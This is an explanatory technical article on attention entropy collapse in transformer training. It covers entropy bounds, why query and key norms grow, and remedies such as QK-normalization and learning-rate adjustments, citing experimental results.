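# Attention entropy collapse and the training methods that limit how sharp attention becomes

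## What is attention entropy, and what does its collapse look like?

Attention entropy measures how widely a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, spreads its attention over its input. It is high when the network draws on many parts of the input at once and zero when it draws on only one. During training, entropy sometimes drops almost to zero. At about the same time, the loss, which is the error that training should reduce, tends to jump or grow without limit. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) named this drop entropy collapse in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. There are several remedies, and at least one, QK-normalization, is now routine. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the language models that use it. Researchers have looked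 much less at how the remedies affect attention in the finished model, or at whether they make the model easier to understand.

### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of words or small patches of an image. It keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. Its standard form comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

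The step starts by multiplying each token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j together fix how much token i takes from token j. The value of token j is what it takes. To get the score for a pair, the network forms the dot product of query and key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in each:

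zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

This score is the attention logit. Logits can have any size and either sign, so a function called softmax turns the logits of one query into positive weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all N keys that the query can reach. The output for token i is the average of the value vectors using these weights. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V gives softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V for the whole operation.

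A layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads, each with its own three matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with d = 64. Language models that generate text add a mask that sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity, so a query gives weight only to its own token and earlier ones.

The division by √d is an early attempt to keep attention from becoming too sharp. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so for d = 64 scores typically have a magnitude of around 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push softmax into a region where it barely responds to small changes, leaving almost no signal for training. Dividing by 8 brings the typical magnitude back to around 1. But this argument assumes random vectors, and √d is a constant,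 so the division doesn't stop the logits from growing once training lengthens the queries and keys.

### Measuring the spread

The attention entropy of query i is the Shannon entropy of its weights:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

Attention entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It ranges from zero, when one key has all the weight (a "one-hot" row), to log N, when all N keys have equal weight (Hong and Lee, 2025, *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*). An entropy of H is what an even spread over e^H keys would give.

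Suppose a query can attend to four keys, with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0. The table shows the effect of dividing or multiplying every logit by five.

| Logits | Weights | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.32, 0.26, 0.21, 0.21 | 1.37 |
| 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 | 1.05 |
| 10, 5, 0, 0 | 0.993, 0.007, under 0.001, under 0.001 | 0.04 |

With four keys, entropy can be at most log 4, or 1.39 nats. The original logits give the same entropy as an even spread over just under three keys. Multiplying them by five puts 99% of the weight on one key. Only the scale of the logits differs between rows, so the ranking of the keys stays the same. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to all four would change nothing. Because it exponentiates those gaps, a moderate increase in scale is enough to turn a mild preference into a near-total one.

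People usually describe this scale as a temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. The last row of the table is the middle row at a temperature of 0.2. Raising the temperature moves the weights towards an even spread, and lowering it drives the entropy towards zero (*Entropy-Guided Attention for Private LLMs*, 2025).

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, compares inputs with 4 and 35 blocks of features. The maximum possible entropy is about 2.6 times higher with 35 blocks, so the study divides each entropy by its own maximum to make them comparable. It also warns against averaging attention weights before computing entropy. Averaging first could hide even a full collapse. If one query gives all its attention to key A and another gives all its attention to key B, each has zero entropy, but their averaged weights have an entropy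 of log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

### What the lengths of queries and keys do

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors, their norms, and on the angle θ between them:

qᵢ · kⱼ = ‖qᵢ‖ ‖kⱼ‖ cos θᵢⱼ

The norms of the query and key vectors set the range of possible logits, and the cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, determines where in that range a logit falls. When d is 64 and the entries have variance 1, both norms are about 8, and no logit can go much above 8 even if the two vectors align perfectly. Logits can reach the hundreds only if the vectors are much longer.

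Tao and colleagues explain that the query and key norms have different effects. The query norm multiplies every logit of that query, as in the rows of the table above. It therefore acts as an inverse temperature for that query, so within the same head, tokens with longer queries attend more sharply. The key norm multiplies one token's logits for all queries. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, describe tokens with large key norms as able to "steal attention globally". That holds for queries that point in roughly the same direction as the key, but where the cosine is negative, a longer key lowers the logit further.

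Key norms can grow uncontrollably during training, but they also carry information the model needs for its predictions. When Tao and colleagues swapped key norms between texts in a 190-million-parameter language model with ordinary attention, leaving the directions of the keys unchanged, the loss rose by 0.188. The main difficulty with simply fixing the norms is that it would remove this information.

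### Collapse during training

Zhai and colleagues tracked attention entropy while training a vision transformer, which classifies images. Even with well-tuned settings, an early fluctuation in the loss coincided with sharp dips in entropy. They then doubled the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, from 5×10⁻⁴ to 1×10⁻³, according to Apple, whose researchers did the work. Attention entropy fell to near zero throughout the network and training diverged. Since entropy cannot be negative, an average near zero means that nearly every query in the layer must put almost all its attention on one key.

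Entropy collapse also accompanied unstable training in other settings. Zhai and colleagues trained a translation model with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers three times from different random starts. Two of the runs diverged, with collapsed entropy in deep layers. Hong and Lee saw a slower collapse in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style language model. Its entropy fell over thousands of steps while the gradient, the vector that determines each weight update, grew longer, and the loss eventually diverged. In a tiny transformer made only of attention layers, the entropy reached zero early and the loss spiked at the same step.

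Zhai and colleagues distinguish entropy collapse from rank collapse, an older diagnosis in which the outputs of attention become the same for every token and the gradients of queries and keys vanish. In entropy collapse, by their account, different queries can each attend to a single, different key, so the outputs stay distinct, and gradients tend to be large.

None of this shows that low entropy causes the damage, and Zhai and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the link was causal. Low entropy can also be useful. A head that copies one earlier word, for example, should put nearly all its attention on that word. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) contrasts Zhai and colleagues' effort to prevent low entropy with work from 2024 that treats sharp attention patterns as useful and tries to preserve them.

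### Collapse and attention sinks

A second kind of concentration appears in almost every large language model, including those that train without trouble. Many queries put a large weight on the same token, usually the first in the text, whatever that token is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the name "attention sink" for such a token. The study found that in texts of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first in all but the two bottom layers.

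Sinks plausibly let a head do almost nothing when no earlier token is relevant. Softmax weights must sum to one, so even then the attention has to go somewhere, as *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token's value vector is close to zero in heads with sinks, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

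Attention sinks and entropy collapse are measured in different directions. In a grid of attention weights with a row for each query and a column for each key, entropy describes a row, while a sink is found by averaging down a column to see how much weight a single key receives from all the queries. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average exceeded 0.3, and found one in about 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B. Hong and Lee's definitions draw the same distinction between rows and columns, although their introduction treats the two names as synonyms.

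Entropy collapse and attention sinks can each occur without the other. If every token attends only to itself, each row has zero entropy but there is no sink. If a query instead gives half its weight to the first of 4,096 tokens and spreads the rest evenly, the sink is strong, but the entropy is 4.85 nats, as much as an even spread over 128 tokens. The causes can differ too. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key has an unusually small norm, and Gu and colleagues found that the sink comes from the small angle between this key and the queries.

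Still, a growing sink lowers entropy, and this makes the usual average hard to read. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, split the entropy of a row exactly. If s is the weight on the sink and π the distribution of the remaining weight among the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one, then

H = H_b(s) + (1 − s) H(π)

where H_b(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s) is the entropy of the two-way division between the sink and everything else. In the example with 4,096 tokens, let the sink grow from 0.5 to 0.95 and leave the rest perfectly even. The entropy drops from 4.85 to 0.61 nats, though attention among the other tokens has not sharpened at all.

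Papamichalis and Ruane applied the identity to checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. In the 410-million-parameter model, entropy fell from 3.63 to 1.52 nats, while entropy among the non-sink tokens changed by only 0.6 nats. Across five model sizes, between 30% and 95% of the fall did not come from sharper attention among those tokens. These figures are tentative because they come from an exploratory analysis. The researchers had predicted in advance that a related measure of spread among the non-sink tokens would stay roughly flat, but this prediction failed at the three smallest sizes. Pythia's training also ran to completion, so the results do not show what happens in a run that diverges. Still, they suggest that a falling entropy curve alone is weak evidence of collapse, unless the curve approaches zero or someone has measured the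 sink separately.

### Four kinds of remedy

Strictly speaking, a regulariser is a term added to the training loss to penalise some property of the network. Of the four main remedies, only the entropy penalty fits that definition. It raises or lowers the loss depending on the level of attention entropy. *Entropy-Guided Attention* computes such a term from the entropy of each head and adds it to the loss with a weight of 10⁻⁵.

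The other methods change how the network computes its logits or how training updates its weights. Zhai and colleagues proved that the lowest entropy a head can reach falls as its query and key matrices grow. They proposed spectral reparameterisation (σReparam), which divides each weight matrix by the most it can stretch any vector and multiplies the result by a learned number. Query-key normalisation (QK-norm) brings every query and key to a standard length before the dot product, usually with a learned scaling that all tokens share. Soft-capping and QK-Clip limit the logits more directly. Soft-capping puts each logit through a curve that levels off at a set maximum, and QK-Clip shrinks a head's query and key weights after a training step if the head's largest logit has exceeded a threshold.

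## Why do attention logits grow, and how large must they be to make attention one-hot?

Attention can become one-hot when its logits are quite small. Among 1,000 keys, one key gets 99% of the weight once its logit is about 11.5 higher than each of the others, whereas the largest logits pass 10,000 in some training runs that diverge. Logits grow because training lengthens the query and key vectors, and they grow faster at high learning rates and in large models.

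### The lowest entropy that a given logit size allows

Zhai and colleagues calculated the lowest attention entropy possible for logits of a given size. Write the N logits of one query as a vector, and let r be the greatest length that this vector can have. The entropy H of that query's attention then satisfies

H ≥ log(1 + (N − 1)b) + r√(N(N − 1)) · b / (1 + (N − 1)b)

where b = exp(−r√(N/(N − 1))).

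To prove this, they used a Lagrange multiplier to minimise the entropy over all logit vectors of length at most r. At the minimum, one key has a positive logit and the other N − 1 keys share a slightly negative one. The gap between these two values is r√(N/(N − 1)), so each other key gets b times the weight of the top key. When N is large, the gap is barely more than r. Putting the attention weights into the entropy formula gives the right-hand side of the bound. The bound is tight because some inputs and weight matrices produce exactly these logits.

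For 1,000 keys, where the maximum entropy is 6.9 nats, the formula gives:

| Length of the logit vector | Weight on the top key at the minimum | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.00004 |

Increasing the length from 5 to 10 reduces the lowest possible entropy from close to the maximum to less than half a nat. For large r, this minimum falls roughly as N·r·e^(−r).

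This is only a lower bound, so a large logit norm makes collapse possible but does not guarantee it. If all 1,000 logits equal 10, the norm is 316, but the attention weights are equal and the entropy is 6.9 nats. If half the logits are 10 and half are −10, the norm is the same and the entropy is 6.2 nats.

The bound is even looser when stated in terms of the weights. Zhai and colleagues bound r by the spectral norm of the query-key matrix, which is the product of a head's query and key weights, times the spectral norm of XXᵀ, where X has one row per token. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. With 1,000 tokens of 768 entries each, and entries of typical size 1, the norm of XXᵀ is at least 1,000. The bound on r then reaches 20 when the query-key matrix has a spectral norm of only 0.02, or 0.16 if the head divides its logits by 8 as usual. For most trained heads,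 the theorem therefore guarantees almost no entropy. It shows why larger weights make collapse possible, but it can't be used to predict when collapse will happen.

### The gap that one-hot attention needs

A complementary condition comes from Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*. If one of N keys has a weight of at least 1 − ε, the highest and lowest logits must differ by at least

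log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε)

The other N − 1 keys share at most ε of the attention weight, so at least one of them has a weight of ε/(N − 1) or less. The ratio of two softmax weights is the exponential of the difference between their logits. Taking logarithms proves the result.

Putting 99% of the attention weight on one of 1,000 keys requires a gap of at least 11.5 between the largest and smallest logits. With 100,000 keys the gap must be at least 16.1, so making the context 100 times longer adds only 4.6. Queries and keys with 64 entries of variance 1 typically give logits of around 1 in size. Scaling both vectors by 3.5 multiplies every logit by about 12, so the logits can easily span the necessary range.

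A wide range isn't sufficient, though. Suppose that nine keys have logits 0.5 below the top one and the other 990 have logits 10 below it. The range is 10, but the top key gets only 15% of the weight because its nine close rivals get most of the rest. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turned this observation into a general rule. For each distance t, count the keys whose logits lie within t of the highest, including the top key itself, and call this number N(t). Then compute

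Λ = max over t > 0 of log N(t) / t

They proved that Λ sets the scale at which attention concentrates. When all logits are multiplied by a factor β as the context grows, the entropy goes to zero if β becomes much larger than Λ, and the two largest weights approach each other if β becomes much smaller. In the example with nine close rivals, Λ is log(10)/0.5, or about 4.6. Multiplying the logits by 4.6 gives the top key just over half the weight, and multiplying them by 10 gives it 94%.

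Random logits have to be much larger than the 11.5 rule suggests before attention is nearly one-hot, because many of them are close to the largest. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, analysed a transformer at initialisation, when its weights are random and its logits follow a normal distribution. In the limit of very long sequences of unrelated tokens, attention starts to concentrate on a few keys once the standard deviation of the logits passes √(2 log N), which is 3.7 for 1,000 keys. At twice that threshold, the squared attention weights of a query sum to 0.5 on average, the same as when two keys share all the weight equally. For the sum to reach 0.9, the standard deviation would have to be ten times the threshold.

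Other theoretical work gives different thresholds, and no single logit size marks the onset of collapse in every model. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model in which the critical multiplier is log N. With a smaller multiplier, all tokens end up pointing in one direction, and with a larger one, each token attends only to itself. Hayase and Karakida attribute such differences to how many logits the models place near the maximum. When they let a 124-million-parameter language model learn its own multiplier for each context length, the multiplier grew roughly as the square root of log N. Qwen-7B-Chat, run on texts longer than those in its training, predicted best with a multiplier that grows as (log N)² or slightly faster.

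### Longer queries and keys

An attention logit is a product of a query and a key, so doubling both weight matrices quadruples it, while doubling the weights of an ordinary layer only doubles its output. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, suspect that this is why attention logits are the first quantity in the network to become very large. In their language models, the logits grew because the queries and keys became longer, and the angle between them did not shrink. The logits also grew when they replaced softmax with a function that acts on each logit separately, so the growth does not require softmax.

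The same product creates a feedback loop. Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, wrote the effect of one training step on the matrix of logits as

ΔL ≈ (Q ΔKᵀ + ΔQ Kᵀ) / √d

If the queries are long, a small change in the keys changes the logits a lot, and so does a small change in the queries if the keys are long. As the queries and keys grow, weight updates of constant size therefore produce larger and larger changes in the logits. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a related loop in the gradients. The gradient for the query weights contains the keys, so fast growth in the key weights tends to speed up growth in the query weights. Many optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, rescale the gradient and so weaken this second loop, but they don't affect the loop that Anson and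 Aitchison describe.

Qi and colleagues tracked the spectral norm of the query-key matrix while training a vision transformer without warm-up, the usual practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually. The norm rose slowly at first, then jumped to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. In a successful run with a long warm-up, it rose to a moderate level and fluctuated there.

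Individual tokens can also drive the growth. Govindarajan and colleagues explain that when attending to a token helps reduce the loss, training lengthens both that token's key and the queries that use it. Tokens that lose attention to the longer key then contribute less to later weight updates, which makes it harder for them to catch up.

Anson and Aitchison tested whether the speed of these changes matters. They trained language models of about one billion parameters at a learning rate of 3×10⁻², high enough to make ordinary training unstable. Reducing the learning rate for the query and key weights alone stabilised it. A refined version sets the learning rate of each query matrix in inverse proportion to the norm of the matching key matrix, and vice versa, so that the largest possible change in the logits no longer depends on the size of the weights. These results trace the problem quite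 precisely to the query and key weights, although the runs lasted only 5,000 steps and used one architecture.

Weights also tend to grow during training. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) documented this in several language models, including Google's T5. The overall norm of T5's weights grew roughly as the square root of training time, according to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021). If the query and key weights grow at this rate and nothing normalises their outputs, the logits grow in proportion to training time.

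Merrill and colleagues proved that such growth pushes a network towards a saturated form, in which only the keys with the highest logit receive attention and tied keys share it equally. Saturated attention can still have high entropy when many keys tie, so very large parameters do not guarantee that a head's attention is narrow. Some of the heads they analysed focused on a few positions, while others averaged over the whole text.

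Part of the growth is probably useful. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions from tables, and some of its heads may work better when they concentrate on a few relevant rows. Training would then tend to increase the learned factors that multiply the logits, even in stable runs. But these factors grew excessively in longer runs and larger models, and versions without QK-norm then had abrupt jumps in the gradient and the loss.

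### Why wide matrices can grow faster under Adam

Adam, a standard optimiser for transformers, divides each entry of the gradient by an estimate of that entry's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Zhai and colleagues showed that, as a result, updates to wide matrices have a large spectral norm.

They considered a square matrix with w rows and w columns. Each entry of its gradient has a mean μᵢⱼ, and random variation between batches of training data adds noise with variance nᵢⱼ². They also replaced Adam's running averages with exact expected values. Before multiplication by the learning rate, the update is then Δᵢⱼ = μᵢⱼ / √(μᵢⱼ² + nᵢⱼ²), and its spectral norm satisfies

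‖Δ‖ ≥ √w · √(1 − (1/w²) Σᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ² / (μᵢⱼ² + nᵢⱼ²))

The proof uses the fact that the spectral norm of such a matrix is at least the square root of the sum of its squared entries, divided by √w. Without noise, every entry of the update is 1 or −1, so the bound is √w, or 64 for a matrix of width 4,096. At that width, the bound is 45 if the noise variance equals the squared mean everywhere, which Zhai and colleagues consider typical, and 6.4 if the variance is 99 times the squared mean. The bound grows with √w as long as the ratio of noise to signal stays the same.

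The real effect may be larger. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) explain in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that updates in ordinary gradient descent have low rank and line up with the layer's inputs. In the extreme case, the gradient is noise-free and has rank one and no zero entries. Dividing each entry by its size then leaves a matrix of ones and minus ones that still has rank one, and its spectral norm is w, not √w. Yang and colleagues conclude that updates to a square matrix should have the same spectral norm at every width for the network to learn at a steady pace. A learning rate that suits a narrow model can therefore be too high for a wide one.

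However, the proposition concerns a single idealised update. Whether the weights keep growing depends on how far successive updates point in the same direction. Wortsman and colleagues also tested μParam, which lowers the learning rate as the matrices get wider. It kept the best learning rate stable across model sizes, but models without QK-norm still became unstable at high learning rates. Adding layers at a fixed width also made instability more common, so matrix width can be only part of the explanation. Other triggers include Muon, a newer optimiser under which *Musec* (2026) reports severe growth in the query and key weights, and rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic.

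### Learning rate and model size

Large training runs are too expensive to repeat just to study how they fail. Wortsman and colleagues therefore looked for the same failures in small models. They trained GPT-2-style language models on web text for 100,000 steps, with a peak learning rate anywhere from 3×10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻¹. To summarise how much the choice matters, they defined learning-rate sensitivity as

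average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*]

Here ℓ(η) is the final validation loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the best loss at any learning rate in the range. Taking the minimum of ℓ(η) and ℓ₀ stops a run with an exploding loss from dominating the average. Sensitivity is zero for a model that trains equally well at every learning rate, but also for one that never learns, so Wortsman and colleagues advise reading it alongside the full curve of loss against learning rate.

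Without QK-norm, small models diverged in the same way as large ones, but at higher learning rates. Two models that differed in size by a factor of about a thousand both showed very large attention logits and a diverging loss. These divergences are slow, unlike the brief loss spikes from which a run often recovers. With QK-norm, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, although larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate.

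Wortsman and colleagues then used the logits to predict a training failure. For each learning rate, they fitted a quadratic curve to the largest first-layer logit as a function of the number of parameters. They measured the logits at step 2,000, while the learning rate was still warming up. Every run whose largest logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged. No model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻² had exceeded that value, but the curve predicted that one with 4.8 billion parameters would. They trained this model without QK-norm, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

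The threshold of 10,000 comes from runs that also varied in learning rate and model size, so either could have produced it. As a first check, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the queries and keys of a 10-million-parameter model to set its largest logit to roughly a chosen value. The loss began to worsen at around 1,000. At 10,000, it was higher than the loss of a model with no attention layers, which predicts each token only from the one before it.

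These values are about 100 to 1,000 times the range that one-hot attention requires. The comparison is inexact because a head's largest logit belongs to one query and one key, and other queries may have much smaller logits. Still, many queries could attend to a single key well before the logits reach the level at which these models failed.

### Upper layers that sharpen too early

Zhu and colleagues studied a milder problem in runs that did not diverge. A transformer's upper layers, those nearer the output, compute attention from features that the lower layers build. If attention in the upper layers sharpens before these features have settled, it may stay concentrated on poorly matched keys. Softmax makes this hard to correct because a key with a tiny weight also receives a tiny gradient.

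They trained a GPT-style model with 270 million parameters and 20 layers on 2.5 billion tokens. In a second version, they cut the learning rate of only the query and key weights in the upper ten layers to a quarter of its normal value early in training. The reduction ended after about 4% of training, once heads in the lower layers had begun to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, a sign that basic copying had developed. The learning rate then returned to normal over the next 1% of training.

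The change lowered the average final loss over three runs from 3.288 to 3.270, and the average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 26.80 to 26.30. The modified model reached the original's final loss with 13% fewer tokens, and its average score on seven benchmarks was 0.4 percentage points higher. In a model with 700 million parameters, perplexity fell less, from 18.23 to 18.10. Halving the learning rate of all weights raised the smaller model's perplexity to 31.4, so slower training in general does not explain the benefit.

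At 3% of training, the upper layers of the modified model had smaller logits than those of the unmodified model (0.43 versus 1.31 on average) and higher entropy (0.97 versus 0.62). The entropy figures appear to be fractions of the maximum, since 0.97 nats would mean fairly sharp attention. An entropy of 62% of the maximum is far above the near-zero values in diverging runs, although Zhu and colleagues call it entropy collapse. Their experiment shows that attention can sharpen early enough to harm learning without coming close to one-hot.

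The original model also came to depend heavily on this early attention. When Zhu and colleagues set the upper query and key weights to zero at that point, which makes upper attention uniform, perplexity rose by 82 in the original model and 0.35 in the modified one. When they did the same at the end of training, the increases were 146 and 17.

A LLaMA-style model of the same size hardly benefited from the slower learning rate. It differs from the GPT-style model in three ways: it uses a simpler normalisation called RMSNorm, it has no constant bias terms, and it has gated feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately after attention. The ordinary kind applies one matrix, a nonlinear function and a second matrix. A gated one computes two projections of its input and multiplies them entry by entry, so a feature has to register in both to get through at full strength.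 SwiGLU and GEGLU are two versions of this design. Zhu and colleagues swapped the components one at a time:

| Architecture | Upper-layer entropy at 3% of training | Perplexity gain from slower upper queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | 0.621 | 0.586 |
| GPT-style with RMSNorm | 0.621 | 0.518 |
| GPT-style without biases | 0.629 | 0.393 |
| GPT-style with SwiGLU | 0.708 | 0.108 |
| GPT-style with GEGLU | 0.729 | 0.055 |
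| LLaMA-style with the GPT model's normalisation | 0.725 | 0.225 |
| LLaMA-style | 0.723 | 0.018 |

Gating made the largest difference. Each row comes from one pair of runs, so the smaller differences, such as the one between SwiGLU and GEGLU, may be noise. Entropy doesn't fully predict the gain, since three of the last four rows have almost the same entropy but gains ranging from 0.018 to 0.225.

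Zhu and colleagues explain both effects with a bound on how far one training step can move the logits that come from unsettled features. Under a condition they checked on their own models, the bound is proportional to ηR², where η is the learning rate of the upper query and key weights and R is the total squared size of the unsettled features. Cutting η to a quarter therefore reduces the bound as much as halving R. Gated layers reduce R because they add less to each token's vector early in training. 3% of the way through training, the typical size of what SwiGLU layers added was 55% smaller than for ordinary layers, and 42% smaller than for ordinary layers with the same number of hidden units. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not show that the logits grow that fast in practice.

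Raising the entropy directly helped much less. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty to the early training loss whenever the average entropy of the upper layers fell below 0.80. This raised the entropy at 3% of training from 0.62 to 0.80 but improved the final perplexity by only 0.06. In a separate run, they instead halved the learning rate of the upper layers' query and key weights. The entropy was similar, at 0.84, but perplexity improved by 0.38. Most of the benefit in these models therefore came from slower changes in the query and key weights rather than from higher entropy itself.

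## Is low entropy itself what breaks training?

Low entropy probably doesn't break training on its own. Some runs recover after their attention entropy collapses, and some successfully trained models have attention maps with almost zero entropy. Forcing entropy down early in training can make a run unstable, but it also changes the logits and the gradients that pass through them. The most controlled experiments so far suggest that the cause is runaway growth in the query and key weights, which can lower entropy as a side effect.

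### Lowering the temperature during training

Zhai and colleagues tested directly whether low entropy breaks training. They used a vision transformer that trained stably on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and divided all its attention logits by a temperature. The temperature started at 1, which has no effect, and they cut it to 0.1 at the start of a chosen epoch (one pass through the training images). Each run lasted 100 epochs, with a constant learning rate after warm-up.

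When they made the cut at epoch 10, during warm-up, entropy in the first layer dropped to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they made it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered but ended up less accurate than a model without the cut. Models also recovered from cuts at epochs 30 and 80.

To explain the difference, they measured loss curvature, the largest eigenvalue (by magnitude) of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Curvature limits how large a learning rate can safely be. Suppose that the loss along one direction is a parabola with curvature λ. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step. For Adam with its usual momentum setting, β₁ = 0.9, the corresponding threshold is

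(2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁)η) = 38/η

The curvature passed this threshold after the cut at epoch 10 but not after the cut at epoch 50. The threshold was at its lowest by epoch 50 because the learning rate had reached its full value, so the later cut must have raised the curvature less. However, the exact crossing point is not very reliable. Adam rescales the step for each weight, so the threshold strictly applies to curvature rescaled in the same way, and Zhai and colleagues define curvature without that rescaling.

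The size of the cut also mattered. Cutting the temperature below 0.15 at epoch 10 made training unstable, while values between 0.16 and 1 lowered entropy only temporarily. Zhai and colleagues also raised the temperature to 100 to check whether any sudden change would do the same damage. Accuracy dropped, but the model recovered.

An intervention like this is better evidence than two curves that move together, but temperature affects more than entropy. Cutting it to 0.1 multiplies the logits by ten and makes every later change in the query or key weights move them ten times as far. Anson and Aitchison found that such oversized changes in the logits can destabilise training. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to those weights also grow by a factor of 100, before counting any change in how softmax responds. Raising the temperature to 100 doesn't control for this, because it makes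 the logits less responsive. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of low entropy from the effect of logits that change too fast, and Zhai and colleagues left the question of causation open.

In some of their other runs, low entropy and instability did not occur together. A translation model with 50 encoder and 50 decoder layers had a small entropy collapse in its encoder, but recovered and converged. Another model of the same depth, without the first model's rescaled skip connections, failed to train because its gradients vanished, while its attention entropy stayed constant. Vision transformers they trained on unlabelled images had two kinds of instability, one that accompanied entropy collapse and one caused by large gradients in the early layers. Freezing the layer that turns image patches into tokens prevented only the second kind.

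Their 32-layer language model, trained on the Wikipedia dataset WikiText-103, had no instability. They suggested that the mask that hides later tokens makes entropy collapse less likely. But the mask doesn't reliably prevent collapse, because Hong and Lee trained GPT-2 Large, which also has this mask, on the same dataset, and its attention entropy approached zero.

### From widely spread logits to large gradients

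Hong and Lee proposed a mechanism that leads from the logits through low entropy to exploding gradients. It starts with the variance of the logits. If the N logits of a query are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and a small variance σ², the expected entropy is approximately

H ≈ log N − (N − 1)σ² / (2N)

Entropy continues to fall as the variance grows. Their proof gives the slope for any σ²:

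dH/dσ² = −E[Varₐ(z)] / (2σ²)

Here Varₐ(z) is the variance of the logits, weighted by attention. It is positive unless all the logits are equal, so a wider spread always means lower expected entropy. Hong and Lee simulated a query with 200 keys, for which the maximum entropy is 5.3 nats. As the standard deviation of the logits rose from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, the entropy fell from 4.9 nats to 3.7, 2.3 and 0.012.

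To link entropy to gradients, Hong and Lee used a known upper bound on how strongly attention's output responds to its input. The bound has two terms. One is the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With N queries and N keys, this norm is 1 if every row is uniform and √N if every row is one-hot. The other term grows with the size of the token vectors and with how strongly the logits respond to them. In their runs, the Frobenius norm and the gradient both rose as entropy fell.

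This part of the argument is weaker, because a large upper bound on the gradients doesn't mean the gradients are large. The Frobenius norm can also be the same for harmless and harmful attention patterns. It is √N, and entropy is zero, both when every token attends only to itself and when all N tokens attend to the same key. In the first case, the attention matrix is the identity and passes gradients back to the values unchanged. In the second, the gradients from all N queries add up at a single value vector. The other term in the bound depends on the query and key weights, so large weights could raise the gradient even at the same entropy.

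Hong and Lee also compared ordinary attention with versions that keep entropy high. One, ReLU kernel attention, replaces the exponential in softmax. It sets the negative entries of each query and key to zero, takes their dot product, and divides by the sum of these products over all keys. Doubling every query and key doesn't change the attention weights because the factor cancels in the division, so longer vectors can't sharpen the attention.

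To isolate attention from the rest of the transformer, they trained a tiny model with five attention layers, no feed-forward layers and only three numbers per token. It had to work out a linear function from examples in a sequence of 20 tokens. They trained it with plain gradient descent at learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10, five times each, and computed the learning-rate sensitivity defined by Wortsman and colleagues, which is lower when the final loss depends less on the learning rate.

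| Type of attention | Learning-rate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 2.30 |
| Softmax over a window of nearby tokens | 2.20 |
| Softmax with σReparam | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid kernel | 1.97 |
| ELU+1 kernel | 1.95 |
| Softmax with QK-norm | 1.14 |
| ReLU kernel | 1.03 |

Entropy collapsed in the three versions with the highest sensitivity and stayed higher in the other four, which fits the proposed mechanism. But the sigmoid and ELU+1 kernels also kept entropy high, and their sensitivity is closer to that of ordinary softmax than to that of the ReLU kernel, even though they differ from the ReLU kernel only in the function they apply to queries and keys. High entropy is therefore not enough to make a model tolerate high learning rates.

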